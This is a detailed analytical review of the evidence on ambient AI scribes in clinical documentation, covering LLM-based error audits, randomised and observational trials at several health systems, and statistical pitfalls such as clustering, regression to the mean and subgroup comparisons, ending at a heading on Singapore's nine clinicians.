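The physicians took about ten minutes to score each summary, so a hospital could not check thousands of notes this way. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same records and scoring rules. On 40 test summaries, the best model's scores had an ICC of 0.818 with the physicians' scores, and each evaluation took 22 seconds. The ICC compares the median of seven runs of the model with the median of the physicians' scores, which evens out disagreements among the runs and among the physicians. The test used summaries of written records, whereas a scribe's note comes from a conversation, where a model has to handle interruptions and changes of mind.

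The Wisconsin team then applied automated PDSQI-9 scoring to 7,966 notes from its scribe programme. Afshar and Baumann report averages of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness, 3.97 for synthesis and 4.99 for comprehensibility. The model detected stigmatising language in 12 notes. Afshar and Baumann do not say whether the model scored drafts or signed notes, so the scores may reflect clinicians' corrections. They also give no scores for notes that clinicians wrote without the scribe.

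Readers cannot tell from an average accuracy score of 4.44 how many notes contained an error. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores varied, was 0.93. If every note had scored at least 3, it could not have been higher than about 0.90, so some notes must have scored lower. A hospital would want to know how many there were and what was wrong with them. It would also need to check for problems these scores don't cover, such as errors in diagnosis codes, which became less accurate during Wisconsin's earlier pilot.

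The thoroughness score may be the least reliable. Fox and colleagues report from a companion study that language models were good at telling clean notes from notes with added or altered content, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. A model can check each sentence of a note against the transcript, but to find an omission it has to work out which of the many things people said belonged in the note.

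### One note in three

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, published the most detailed audit of commercial scribes and released its prompts and findings. They ran 142 consultations through three scribes, one of which wrote two drafts per consultation using different templates, for a total of 565 drafts.

None of the consultations was live. Fifty-seven were Babylon's recorded mock consultations, 45 came from the public test set ACI-Bench, and the team wrote the other 40, including 30 with details intended to cause errors. The scribes received audio or a transcript but no patient record.

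The audit had three steps:

1. A language model searched every draft 12 times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.
2. Two models from different companies compared each of these candidates with the draft and the transcript. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if they could defensibly do so.
3. When the two disagreed, a third model decided.

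The reviewing models upheld 618 candidates from 177 of the 565 drafts, so 31.3% of drafts had at least one verified failure (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors because different searches often found the same one.

The largest group of findings, 111, concerned allergies and medication. Another 93 were invented names or sexes. One scribe, for example, called a patient Gemzar, the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe with access to the patient's record might have avoided that mistake. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of drafts with a failure falls to 24.8%. The audit also found an error outside the usual categories. When a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as the treatment.

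The overall failure rate depends heavily on which consultations are used. Fox and colleagues found failures in 43.4% of drafts from the Babylon recordings but in 13.5% of those from the ten scripts written without traps. The audit therefore can't show how often these scribes would fail in a particular clinic.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those to be real errors. This check can't show whether the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake.

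### The same candidates under another instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the result depended on the reviewers. They took 115 of the drafts, with 1,295 candidate errors, and gave one model a more lenient instruction. The model now had to uphold any candidate that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor one. The candidates, the evidence and the model stayed the same.

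| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Drafts with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, so almost every draft was now counted as having an error. The count also depended on the model. GPT-5.5 flagged errors in twice as many drafts as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction.

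The strict and lenient instructions set different standards for what counts as an error, so neither gives the true error rate. For text under the wrong heading, the strict reviewers upheld 4.3% of candidate errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is usually worth moving, but a strict reviewer can easily argue that it does no harm.

The strict instruction also changed the mix of errors counted. Across the full audit, the reviewers upheld 32.2% of candidate errors about wrong doses or measurements but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing fact mattered. Of 40 rejected omissions sampled, the reviewers had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits with human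 reviewers, but that doesn't necessarily mean these scribes omitted less.

The unit of counting can affect the reported error rate just as much. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in notes written by a language model. If each note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination, and a vendor could advertise either figure.

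An error rate therefore means little unless readers know what standard the reviewers used. NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring it. If one supplier reports errors in 5% of notes and another in 30%, their scribes may be equally good. Fox and colleagues' 31.3% and the 32% at UC Davis are probably similar by coincidence, because the Davis physicians counted anything they thought posed some risk.

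A buyer should ask whether the supplier checked drafts or signed notes, whether reviewers had the recording, and what they counted as an error. Having the same reviewers assess notes from competing scribes and from clinicians under one standard would be even better. The standard might be too strict or too lenient, but it would be the same for every note.

### From an error to an injury

Researchers know much less about which errors survive into signed notes and harm patients. Sorin and Klang want studies to follow errors from the draft to the signed note, and then into referrals, orders and later notes. A wrong dose in one note, for instance, could end up on the next medication list. As an easier first step, Fox and colleagues suggest giving clinicians drafts with known errors and seeing how many they catch at a realistic speed. Researchers can't measure this from signed notes alone, because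 corrected errors no longer appear in them.

Harm seldom appears in trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month randomised trial with 238 physicians in Los Angeles. The physicians assigned to a scribe used it in about 15,250 visits and said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but the trial recorded only one mild adverse event and no others.

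Both results could be accurate, because several things have to go wrong before an error hurts someone. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of drafts contain a serious error, clinicians miss one in ten of those errors, and one in 100 of the missed errors harms a patient. That would be one injury per 20,000 visits. On average, there would be fewer than one injury in a trial of 15,250 visits, and 500 a year in a health service with ten million annual visits. A study the size of Babylon's, with 307 visits, would have about a 1 in 65 chance of including any. A small study with no recorded harm is therefore hardly any evidence of safety.

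A short trial can also end before an error causes harm. A false allergy may not matter until an emergency years later, when the doctor on duty may not know that an AI scribe wrote the entry.

Incident reports could help because they collect rare events from many hospitals over many years. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, suggest mandatory reporting for generative medical AI, monitoring after release, and new evaluations when the underlying models change. They argue that vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety data, since regulators do not require it for many scribes. A good report can also explain how an error got through. If several hospitals reported that a scribe had recorded treatments the doctor had ruled out, the vendor could look for a common cause.

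Incident reports can't provide an error rate, because many incidents go unreported and the number of visits that used the scribe may be unknown. Incidents went unreported in San Francisco even though physicians could send comments from within the app. Reports also don't show whether scribes cause more harm than they prevent. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that tired, overloaded clinicians make mistakes too, and that a scribe may reduce those mistakes.

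Investigators also need records of the conversation and the scribe's output. The system in Olsen and colleagues' study deleted the audio immediately and the transcript and draft within 24 hours. This protects patients' privacy, but if someone finds a wrong dose in a note a month later, investigators may not be able to tell whether the scribe transcribed it incorrectly, the doctor misspoke, or someone introduced the error while editing the note.

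## How can a study separate the scribe's effect from everything else?

To find out what a scribe changed, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The simplest approach is to measure the same clinicians before and after they get the scribe and attribute the difference to it. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that the share of Mass General Brigham clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days. Olson and colleagues found a smaller fall in their six health systems, and neither study had a control group. At Mass General Brigham, 37% of the clinicians said they used the scribe's drafts in fewer than a quarter of their visits or not at all, so the drafts alone seem unlikely to have produced such a large improvement.

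### What else changes before and after

Most studies follow clinicians who asked for a scribe, and these volunteers can differ from their colleagues. At the University of Chicago, Pearlman and colleagues compared 125 clinicians who used a scribe with 478 who did not. The users were more often women (66% against 56%) and scored higher on Epic's measure of how well they used the EHR's features (4.8 against 3.7). Clinicians who already use those features well may learn a scribe faster than their colleagues, so the results of a before-and-after study of volunteers might not apply to other clinicians.

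Clinicians may also volunteer when work is going unusually badly. An extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose clinicians average 2.0 on a burnout scale, and a group averaging 3.0 one month signs up for a scribe. When planning the Wisconsin trial, Afshar and Baumann assumed a correlation of 0.65 between two scores from the same clinician. With that correlation, the group's next average would be about 2.65 even if nobody got a scribe. That fall of 0.35 points is close to the 0.44 that the trial found.

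Something like this may have happened in Chicago. The median user's time to close an encounter (finish its paperwork) fell from 24.4 hours before the pilot to 17.3 hours during it. Non-users took 16.9 hours before the pilot and 17.7 hours during it, so the users had started behind and caught up. When Pearlman and colleagues compared users with similar non-users, the difference was no longer significant. They point out that the estimate still favoured the scribe and that closing times vary greatly, so the scribe may have contributed.

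Workload also changes with the season. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians without a scribe cut their average time per note by 18 seconds, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, as UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports. Physicians with Nabla's scribe cut theirs by 41 seconds. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 41 seconds to the scribe. Physicians may have become faster even without a scribe because the trial ran from November to early January and the holidays made work lighter, or because they knew researchers were timing their notes.

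Training is harder to separate from the scribe. The Chicago volunteers had to attend an hour of live training by the vendor, and an hour spent thinking about how to write notes could help even a doctor who never turns the scribe on. Unless researchers train the control group too, they are measuring the combined effect of the scribe and its training. That may be good enough for a hospital that will always provide both.

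### Weighting the controls in Chicago

Pearlman and colleagues used weighting to make scribe users and non-users more alike. They first estimated each clinician's propensity score, which is the probability of being a user given characteristics such as sex, specialty, years in practice and time previously spent in notes. They then weighted each user by the probability of *not* being one, and each non-user by the probability of being one.

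A user with an 80% propensity score therefore counts as 0.2 of a person, and a non-user with the same score as 0.8. The method gives little weight to clinicians who were almost certain to be in their own group, because the other group has few comparable clinicians. After weighting, both groups were 62.8% women and had spent an average of 11.0 minutes in notes per appointment before the pilot.

In the weighted comparison, users spent 15.9% less time in notes per appointment (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 21.2%) and 8.5% less in the EHR as a whole (3.9% to 12.8%). After-hours time, appointment length and the number of appointments did not differ significantly.

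The 15.9% reduction amounts to 1.8 minutes, much more than the fall in unweighted median time in notes, which was half a minute among users and 0.2 minutes among non-users. The difference may arise because the weighted model estimates a change in the average, which a few very slow note-writers pull well above the median. If those clinicians saved the most time, the average would fall much further than the median.

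Weighting can balance only what researchers have measured. Pearlman and colleagues had no data on how complicated the patients were or how keen each clinician was on new technology. They also excluded enrolled clinicians who never used the scribe, some of whom may have decided that it would not help them.

### Comparing two changes at five centres

A study can also compare how much two groups changed rather than where they ended up, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any stable difference between the groups, even one that nobody measured. If keen clinicians always write notes two minutes faster than others, those two minutes cancel out.

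Rotenstein and colleagues used this method to compare the 1,809 adopters in their five-centre study with the other 6,772 clinicians. Adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight scheduled hours, while the other clinicians' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66. If adopters' time had risen by the same amount, it would have reached 2.79 hours, so the estimated saving was 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes. Without the control group, the estimate would have been 7 minutes, so a control group can raise the estimated saving as well as lower it.

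| Outcome | Adopters | Non-adopters | Raw difference in changes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, hours | 2.68 to 2.57 | 2.55 to 2.66 | −13 min | −16.0 min (−18.3 to −13.7) |
| Total EHR time, hours | 7.36 to 6.77 | 7.03 to 6.87 | −26 min | −13.4 min (−17.7 to −9.1) |
| Work outside work, hours | 3.53 to 3.28 | 3.53 to 3.50 | −13 min | −3.1 min (−6.8 to +0.5) |
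| Visits per week | 28.2 to 26.8 | 26.3 to 24.5 | +0.4 | +0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) |

All the times are per eight scheduled hours. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* (Shroff, 2026) gives the saving as 16 minutes per visit, which can't be right. Adopters started with about 161 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, so saving 16 minutes per visit would have eliminated nearly all of it after ten visits.

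The raw and adjusted figures differ partly because they date the start of scribe use differently. In the raw averages, the "after" period begins for everyone at a centre when the first clinician there gets the scribe. If a doctor gets access ten months later, those ten months without a scribe still count as "after", which makes the saving look too small. The adjusted analysis compares each clinician's own figures before and after that clinician's start date, and removes changes that affected everyone in a given month.

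Unlike timing of that kind, the mix of centres might explain why the raw saving in total EHR time is twice the adjusted one. Three-quarters of the non-adopters worked at Mass General Brigham, compared with about a fifth of the adopters, so the raw averages also compare different hospitals over different months. The documentation result is the most robust of the four because it is similar whether raw or adjusted. For work outside work, the adjusted saving was not significant in the main analysis, but it was when the researchers left out either Mass General Brigham or UC Davis, or used another statistical method.

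The extra half a visit a week reflects a smaller decline among adopters, since both groups saw fewer patients than before. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that adoption added $167 per clinician per month in visit revenue, before the cost of the scribe.

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the scribe, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, so they check whether the groups had similar trends before adoption. Rotenstein and colleagues found no clear difference in trend in most of the months before adoption. But a doctor might sign up for a scribe in the same month that a heavy teaching commitment ends, and data from earlier months would not show the improvement that was coming anyway.

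Clinicians opted in at four of the five centres, so those who adopted the scribe may already have differed from those who didn't. In the most helpful check, Rotenstein and colleagues excluded clinicians who never adopted it and compared adopters only with those who would get the scribe later. The results were similar. This check would still miss differences related to when clinicians chose to start.

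### Three groups in Los Angeles

Random assignment deals with both problems, because neither a doctor's enthusiasm nor timing can influence who gets the scribe. Gong and colleagues consider two randomised trials, including one from UCLA, the best evidence on scribes and workload. The UCLA trial assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to Nabla's scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or neither for two months. With about 80 physicians in each group, chance could still have made the groups uneven, so the researchers restricted the random draw to allocations that balanced time spent in notes, burnout and clinic days.

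The registration record, as reproduced by Syfrah (2025), defines the main outcome as each physician's time per note in the second month, compared with that physician's average over the previous six months. Leaving out the first month gave physicians time to learn the software. The effects below come from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* and are all relative to the control group.

| Outcome | Nabla (95% confidence interval) | DAX (95% confidence interval) |
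|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Mini-Z, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4 | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |

DAX users reported about as much relief as Nabla users, even though DAX barely sped up their note-writing. The trial can't separate real relief from enthusiasm for a new tool.

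Physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies about equally often with DAX (an average rating of 2.7 out of 5) and Nabla (2.8). UCLA Health says the most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. Randomisation can't show whether the scribes changed the number of errors in notes, because the control group had no drafts to rate and nobody counted the errors in its notes.

The control group's working conditions also differed slightly from usual care. *Evaluation of Patient Experience in Ambient AI Scribe Encounters* (2025), the protocol for a later analysis of the same trial, explains that physicians who normally worked with a human scribe agreed to go without one, even if they were assigned to the control group. Any physicians assigned to that group after giving up a scribe would have been writing more than they were used to, which would make the software look more helpful than it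 was.

### From 9.5% to an effect per visit

At UCLA, Nabla users turned their scribe on in only 29.5% of 23,653 visits, and DAX users in only 33.5% of 24,696. The researchers still used an intention-to-treat analysis, which means they analysed every physician in the group they had been randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the scribe.

Leaving out visits in which nobody used the scribe would bring back the bias that randomisation removed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency department where doctors spent 28% less time on documentation in visits with the scribe. But they had mostly chosen it for less urgent patients who needed no interpreter, so many of those notes would probably have been quicker to write even without it.

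Intention to treat estimates what happens when a health system offers the scribe to physicians like these. A doctor may want to know what it does when it is on. If the scribe changes nothing in the visits where it is off, the overall effect is the effect in the other visits multiplied by their share:

effect per visit used = overall effect ÷ share of visits used

For Nabla, the estimated saving is 9.5% ÷ 0.295, or about 32%, and dividing the interval by 0.295 as well gives 6% to 58%. Nabla users saved 23 seconds more per note than the controls, which becomes about 78 seconds per note written with the scribe. For DAX, the estimated saving is 5%, with an interval from 28% quicker to 18% slower.

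The calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold. A physician who sees how the scribe organises a history may start writing better notes without it, and that saving would be counted as an effect of the visits with the scribe. The published shares cover both months of the trial, while the outcome covers only the second. If physicians used the scribe more in the second month, the true effect per visit would be smaller than calculated. The 32% estimate also applies only to the visits in which physicians chose to use Nabla. They probably left out visits where they expected it to be useless, so using it in every visit might not save 32%.

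Still, the calculation helps explain why studies seem to disagree. In Chicago, clinicians used their scribe in 48.3% of visits and saved 15.9% overall, which works out at 33% for each visit in which they used it, almost the same as for Nabla. The intervals are wide, so the match may be due to chance. But a health system that sees a small overall saving should check how often clinicians use the scribe before concluding that the software is at fault.

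### Is Nabla faster than DAX?

Nabla's saving was statistically significant and DAX's was not, but that doesn't show that Nabla is the better product. A buyer could easily conclude otherwise from *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), in which Nabla publicised its own result. If DAX had saved 7.0%, with the same margin of error, its interval would have run from a saving of 14.7% to an increase of 0.7%. Its saving would still have been "not significant", although the two products would have been only 2.5 points apart.

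The task load scores show how misleading this can be. DAX's result is significant and Nabla's is just short of significance, but the two differ by eight points on a 400-point scale, which is too little to justify choosing DAX.

To learn whether two products differ, researchers have to compare them directly. The abstract of an earlier version of the UCLA paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reported that Nabla users' time per note fell by 7.8% more than DAX users' (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 15.5%, p = 0.05). This is borderline evidence for Nabla, and the true gap could be close to zero. The abstract of the published version leaves the comparison out.

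The same mistake is easy to make with subgroups. In Chicago, women saved a statistically significant 18.4% of their time in notes and men a non-significant 8.2%, but a rough test using the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between them. The five-centre study has stronger evidence of a difference, because women there saved 19.9 minutes and men 10.8, with intervals that do not overlap. But those women also started with much more documentation time, 3.09 hours compared with 2.11 for men, so the proportions saved were closer, at about 11% and 9%.

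### Three waves in Wisconsin

A trial like UCLA's leaves a third of its volunteers without the scribe they signed up for. The University of Wisconsin's health system instead used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone gets the scribe but starts at a randomly assigned time. Afshar and Baumann's team randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves with a similar mix of specialties and followed them for 24 weeks.

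| | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (22 clinicians) | No scribe | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 2 (21 clinicians) | No scribe | No scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 3 (23 clinicians) | No scribe | No scribe | No scribe | Scribe |

These dates come from the trial's registration, as shown in Veeva's *Ambient AI for Provider Well Being*. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* gives the starting weeks as 1, 7 and 13, perhaps counting from the end of the first six weeks. The registered dates fit the results better. Under those dates, clinicians had access to the scribe for half of the total time. The median clinician used it for 71% of notes while they had access, so it should have produced around 36% of all notes. With the other dates, the expected share would be 53%. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower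 Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports 38%.

In weeks 7 to 12, researchers can compare wave 1 with colleagues who are still waiting for the scribe, and an outside event such as a flu outbreak would affect both groups. They can also compare each clinician's results with that clinician's earlier ones. Afshar and Baumann's statistical model combined the two kinds of comparison. Its weakness is in separating the scribe's effect from other changes over time, because more clinicians have the scribe as the weeks pass and none are left as controls in the last six weeks. The model therefore has to estimate how well-being would have changed without the scribe, and an error there would distort the estimate of the scribe's effect.

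The trial had two primary outcomes, both from the Professional Fulfillment Index. The burnout score, which combines work exhaustion and disengagement from other people, fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62, p < 0.001). The average burnout score at the start was 2.49. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28, p = 0.04).

The p-value of 0.04 for fulfilment was not significant in this trial, though it usually would be. The trial had two primary outcomes, and testing each at the 5% level could have raised the chance of at least one false positive to nearly 10%. Afshar and Baumann therefore split the 5% and required a p-value below 0.025 for each outcome. A confidence interval matching this threshold would run from about −0.02 to 0.30, which includes zero (no effect). The scribe may have raised fulfilment a little, but the evidence is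 much weaker than for burnout.

By chance, wave 3 also started with a higher average burnout score (2.74) than the other two waves (2.36 and 2.33). If clinicians in wave 3 were just having a bad few weeks, their scores would have improved while they waited, and the scribe would have looked less effective than it was. So this imbalance is unlikely to explain the result.

Among the secondary outcomes, time in notes fell by 0.36 hours a day (0.17 to 0.55) and work outside work by half an hour (0.09 to 0.90), but only the reduction in time in notes remained after the outlier check.

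A randomised trial can include comparisons that are not randomised. Professional coders checked 6,110 of the Wisconsin notes, half of them written with the scribe, for how well the diagnosis codes matched the documentation. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. But clinicians with access to the scribe chose which notes to use it for. If they chose straightforward visits, the codes would have been easier to get right.

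### What randomisation cannot fix

A study can't hide from doctors whether a scribe is writing their notes. UCLA's registration says physicians were not told which of the two products they had, but those in the control group obviously knew they had neither. Someone who volunteered for a scribe and didn't get one may report feeling worse out of disappointment, which would exaggerate the scribe's benefit. This is less likely to affect the logs than the surveys.

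The evidence on burnout comes from surveys, and the logs support it only modestly. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-centre study, said in Mass General Brigham's announcement that the time savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout that earlier studies had reported. The Wisconsin effect did not clearly change over the trial, which is one reason to take it seriously, because excitement about a new tool would probably wear off. However, 18 weeks, the longest that anyone had the scribe, may be too short for that to happen.

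Comparing two scribes makes participants' expectations more equal, but it measures the difference between the scribes rather than the effect of using one. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* describes a trial that randomised 160 participants to use two scribes in turn and analysed 136 of them. Burnout fell with both products, with no meaningful difference between them. Randomisation supports only the comparison between products. The fall in burnout is a before-and-after result, because the trial didn't assign anyone to work without a scribe.

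Trials also recruit willing people. Clinicians in Wisconsin had to be willing to use the scribe, see at least 20 patients a week, complete the training and own an Apple device. UCLA recruited 313 physicians through emails and referrals from department leaders, and 238 qualified. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among those who joined, but it can't show how the scribe would affect a sceptical clinician whose hospital switched it on for everyone. Even UCLA's volunteers used it in only about 30% of visits.

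Patients can also opt out, and fewer than 10% did at UCLA. If researchers count all of a physician's notes, as UCLA did for its main outcome, these visits stay in the analysis and don't bias it. Opt-outs can bias a study of only recorded visits, because patients who refuse may have more sensitive things to discuss. UCLA's patient-experience analysis also leaves out visits that weren't in English, and it has 749 completed surveys from 36,235 eligible visits. Although physicians were assigned at random, the patients who completed a survey were not a random sample.

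Financial interests can influence a trial even when its groups are fair. Neither trial lists a scribe company among its funders, but Mass General Brigham was invested in Abridge when it took part in the five-centre study, which included Abridge's scribe. Health systems also have a stake in the results. UCLA was already planning to give one of the two products to all its physicians in spring 2025, so a finding that neither was worth having would have been awkward.

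Registering a trial's outcomes in advance makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever result looks best afterwards. UCLA submitted its registration on 9 December 2024, five weeks after the trial began and less than four weeks before it ended. By then, some physicians had started the second month, which the main outcome depends on.

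## What can five or ten clinicians show?

The Wisconsin trial produced more than 71,000 notes, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, but its researchers planned it around the number of clinicians, 66. Small studies are easy to misjudge because readers notice the number of consultations more readily than the number of clinicians. Babylon's live test covered 307 consultations held by only five GPs, and Singapore's observers timed 169 held by nine hospital specialists.

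### Why 307 consultations are not 307 results

A GP who copied the last ten drafts will probably copy the next one. At Babylon, GP A copied 97% of the scribe's text over 101 consultations. The researchers would have learned more about A from another hundred consultations with A, but nothing about any other GP.

Statisticians call this likeness between one clinician's consultations clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which researchers also use to measure agreement between people who rate notes. Here the ICC is the share of the variation in a result that comes from differences between clinicians. It ranges from 0, when two consultations by the same clinician are no more alike than two by different clinicians, to 1, when all of a clinician's consultations give the same result.

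The ICC feeds into the design effect, which shows how much information clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the average number of consultations per clinician. Dividing the total number of consultations by the design effect gives the number of independent consultations that would be equally informative.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports an ICC of 0.39 for documentation time among 100 physicians at Stanford. If the same ICC applied to Babylon's GPs, who averaged 61.4 consultations each, the design effect would be 1 + 60.4 × 0.39, or about 24.6. The 307 consultations would then carry about as much information as 12 independent ones.

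Stanford's figure seems reasonable for Babylon, although it comes from another country and a different outcome. If the GPs copied each draft either whole or not at all, their results imply an ICC of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, and a higher one if they copied parts. An estimate from five GPs is very rough, so it helps to see how the answer changes with the ICC.

| ICC | Design effect | Independent consultations that 307 are worth |
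|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 307 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 191 |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 76 |
| 0.39 | 24.6 | 12 |
| 1 | 61.4 | 5 |

The right row depends on the outcome. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a median ICC of 0.01 across 17 primary care studies, but that ICC measured how alike patients of the same practice were. Doctors have their own habits when writing notes, so the ICC for notes by the same doctor is likely to be much higher.

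*Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* (Knox and Chondros, 2004) shows how widely the ICC can vary within one study. It used records of 100 consecutive encounters from each of 1,047 Australian GPs. The ICC was 0.005 for whether the GP dealt with an eye problem, 0.059 for a psychological problem and 0.451 for whether the patient spoke a language other than English at home. For language, 100 encounters with one GP gave about as much information as two independent encounters.

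Collecting more consultations from the same clinicians soon adds little. If each of Babylon's five GPs had held 1,000 consultations with the scribe, the total would have been worth about 13 independent ones at an ICC of 0.39. The 307 they actually held were worth nearly as many. The same 307 spread across ten GPs would have been worth about 24.

In the survey that *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes, laboratory data cost little once a practice had joined, so the researchers collected them from about 121 patients per practice. Interviews cost more, so they limited those to an average of 14.5 per practice. Researchers who hire an observer for a scribe study have a similar choice about how to spend their money, and a day with a new clinician will usually be more useful than another day with one the observer has already watched.

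### When each clinician works both ways

The formula applies when a study describes one group of clinicians, as Babylon's did, or compares clinicians who have a scribe with different clinicians who don't. It does not apply in the same way when every clinician works both with and without the scribe.

*Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) explains why. It covers patients treated at different centres, but the same reasoning works for consultations held by different clinicians. If each clinician contributes equally to both sides of a comparison, the design effect is 1 − ICC. With an ICC of 0.39 that is 0.61, so 100 consultations give about as much precision as 164 independent ones. A slow typist is slow with and without the scribe, so comparing the typist with themselves removes that source of variation.

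The results from Singapore fit this. When Tan and colleagues treated all 169 consultations as independent, the reduction in computer time had a p-value of 0.07. When their model accounted for which clinician held each consultation and whether the patient was new, the p-value fell to 0.04.

But Vierron and Giraudeau's calculation assumes that the treatment has the same effect everywhere. Stable differences between clinicians cancel out, but differences in how much the scribe helps each of them do not. Suppose a scribe saves half of all doctors three minutes a note and the other half nothing, for a true average saving of 1.5 minutes. If a study recruits four doctors who benefit and one who doesn't, its average will be 2.4 minutes. With five doctors picked at random, the result will be wrong by at least 0.9 minutes in 37.5% of studies, even if each doctor holds a million consultations.

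A very small Canadian study shows that such differences can be real. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Patterson, Kovacs and Lees (2025) describe two resident doctors in palliative medicine who documented their visits twice, once by dictating and once by editing a scribe's draft. The study could compare times for 17 visits, ten by one resident and seven by the other. One resident saved a significant amount of time and the other saved essentially none, so an average would describe neither. The difference between the two was also statistically significant.

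The resident who saved no time was faster than the other with both methods. Patterson and colleagues suggest that people who already dictate efficiently have less to gain. That is plausible, but the residents also worked in different months and wrote their own instructions for the scribe. With only two residents, the study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### Babylon's five GPs, recalculated

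Knoll and colleagues published a separate row for each GP, so readers can work out how much the results depend on one person. GP A conducted a third of the consultations and accounts for 61% of the copying when each consultation counts equally.

| Way of averaging the share copied | All five GPs | Without GP A |
|---|---|---|
| Each consultation counts equally | 52% | 30% |
| Each GP counts equally | 45% | 32% |
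| Median GP | 42% | 33% |

A vendor could report that clinicians copied more than half of what the scribe wrote, but without clinician A the figure would have been less than a third.

One unusual clinician can distort the results of even a large study. Knox and Chondros found a GP who had dealt with blood-related problems in more than half of his or her encounters. Removing that GP from the sample of 1,047 cut the ICC for these problems from 0.027 to 0.011.

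Treating Babylon's 307 consultations as independent gives an average share copied of 52%, give or take six percentage points at most. If the five GPs are the sample instead, the average is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. The second interval is so wide that it is nearly useless, but it more accurately describes what data from five GPs can show about other GPs.

All five GPs wanted to keep the scribe, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The exact 95% confidence interval for five out of five runs from 48% to 100%. If only 48% of similar GPs wanted to continue, five chosen at random would all say yes about one time in 40. The result therefore makes it unlikely that most similar GPs would reject the scribe, but the share who want it could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. It also applies only to GPs willing to join such a test.

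Five GPs are also too few for a two-sided sign test to show that their ratings improved at the usual threshold of 0.05. The test ignores the size of each change, and its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. Five tosses come up all heads or all tails 2 times in 32, so the lowest possible p-value for five people is 0.0625, even if every GP had found it easier to focus on the patient. With six GPs, the lowest possible value is about 0.03.

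A t test can give a smaller p-value because it uses the size of the changes. However, it assumes that the changes roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution, and five changes are too few to check that. Knoll and colleagues published only the average ratings, so readers can't apply either test. The average for focusing on the patient rose by 2.1 points, or 10.5 points across the five GPs. Two GPs who each raised their score by five points would account for nearly all of that increase, even if the other three scores barely changed.

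### Singapore's nine clinicians, recalculated

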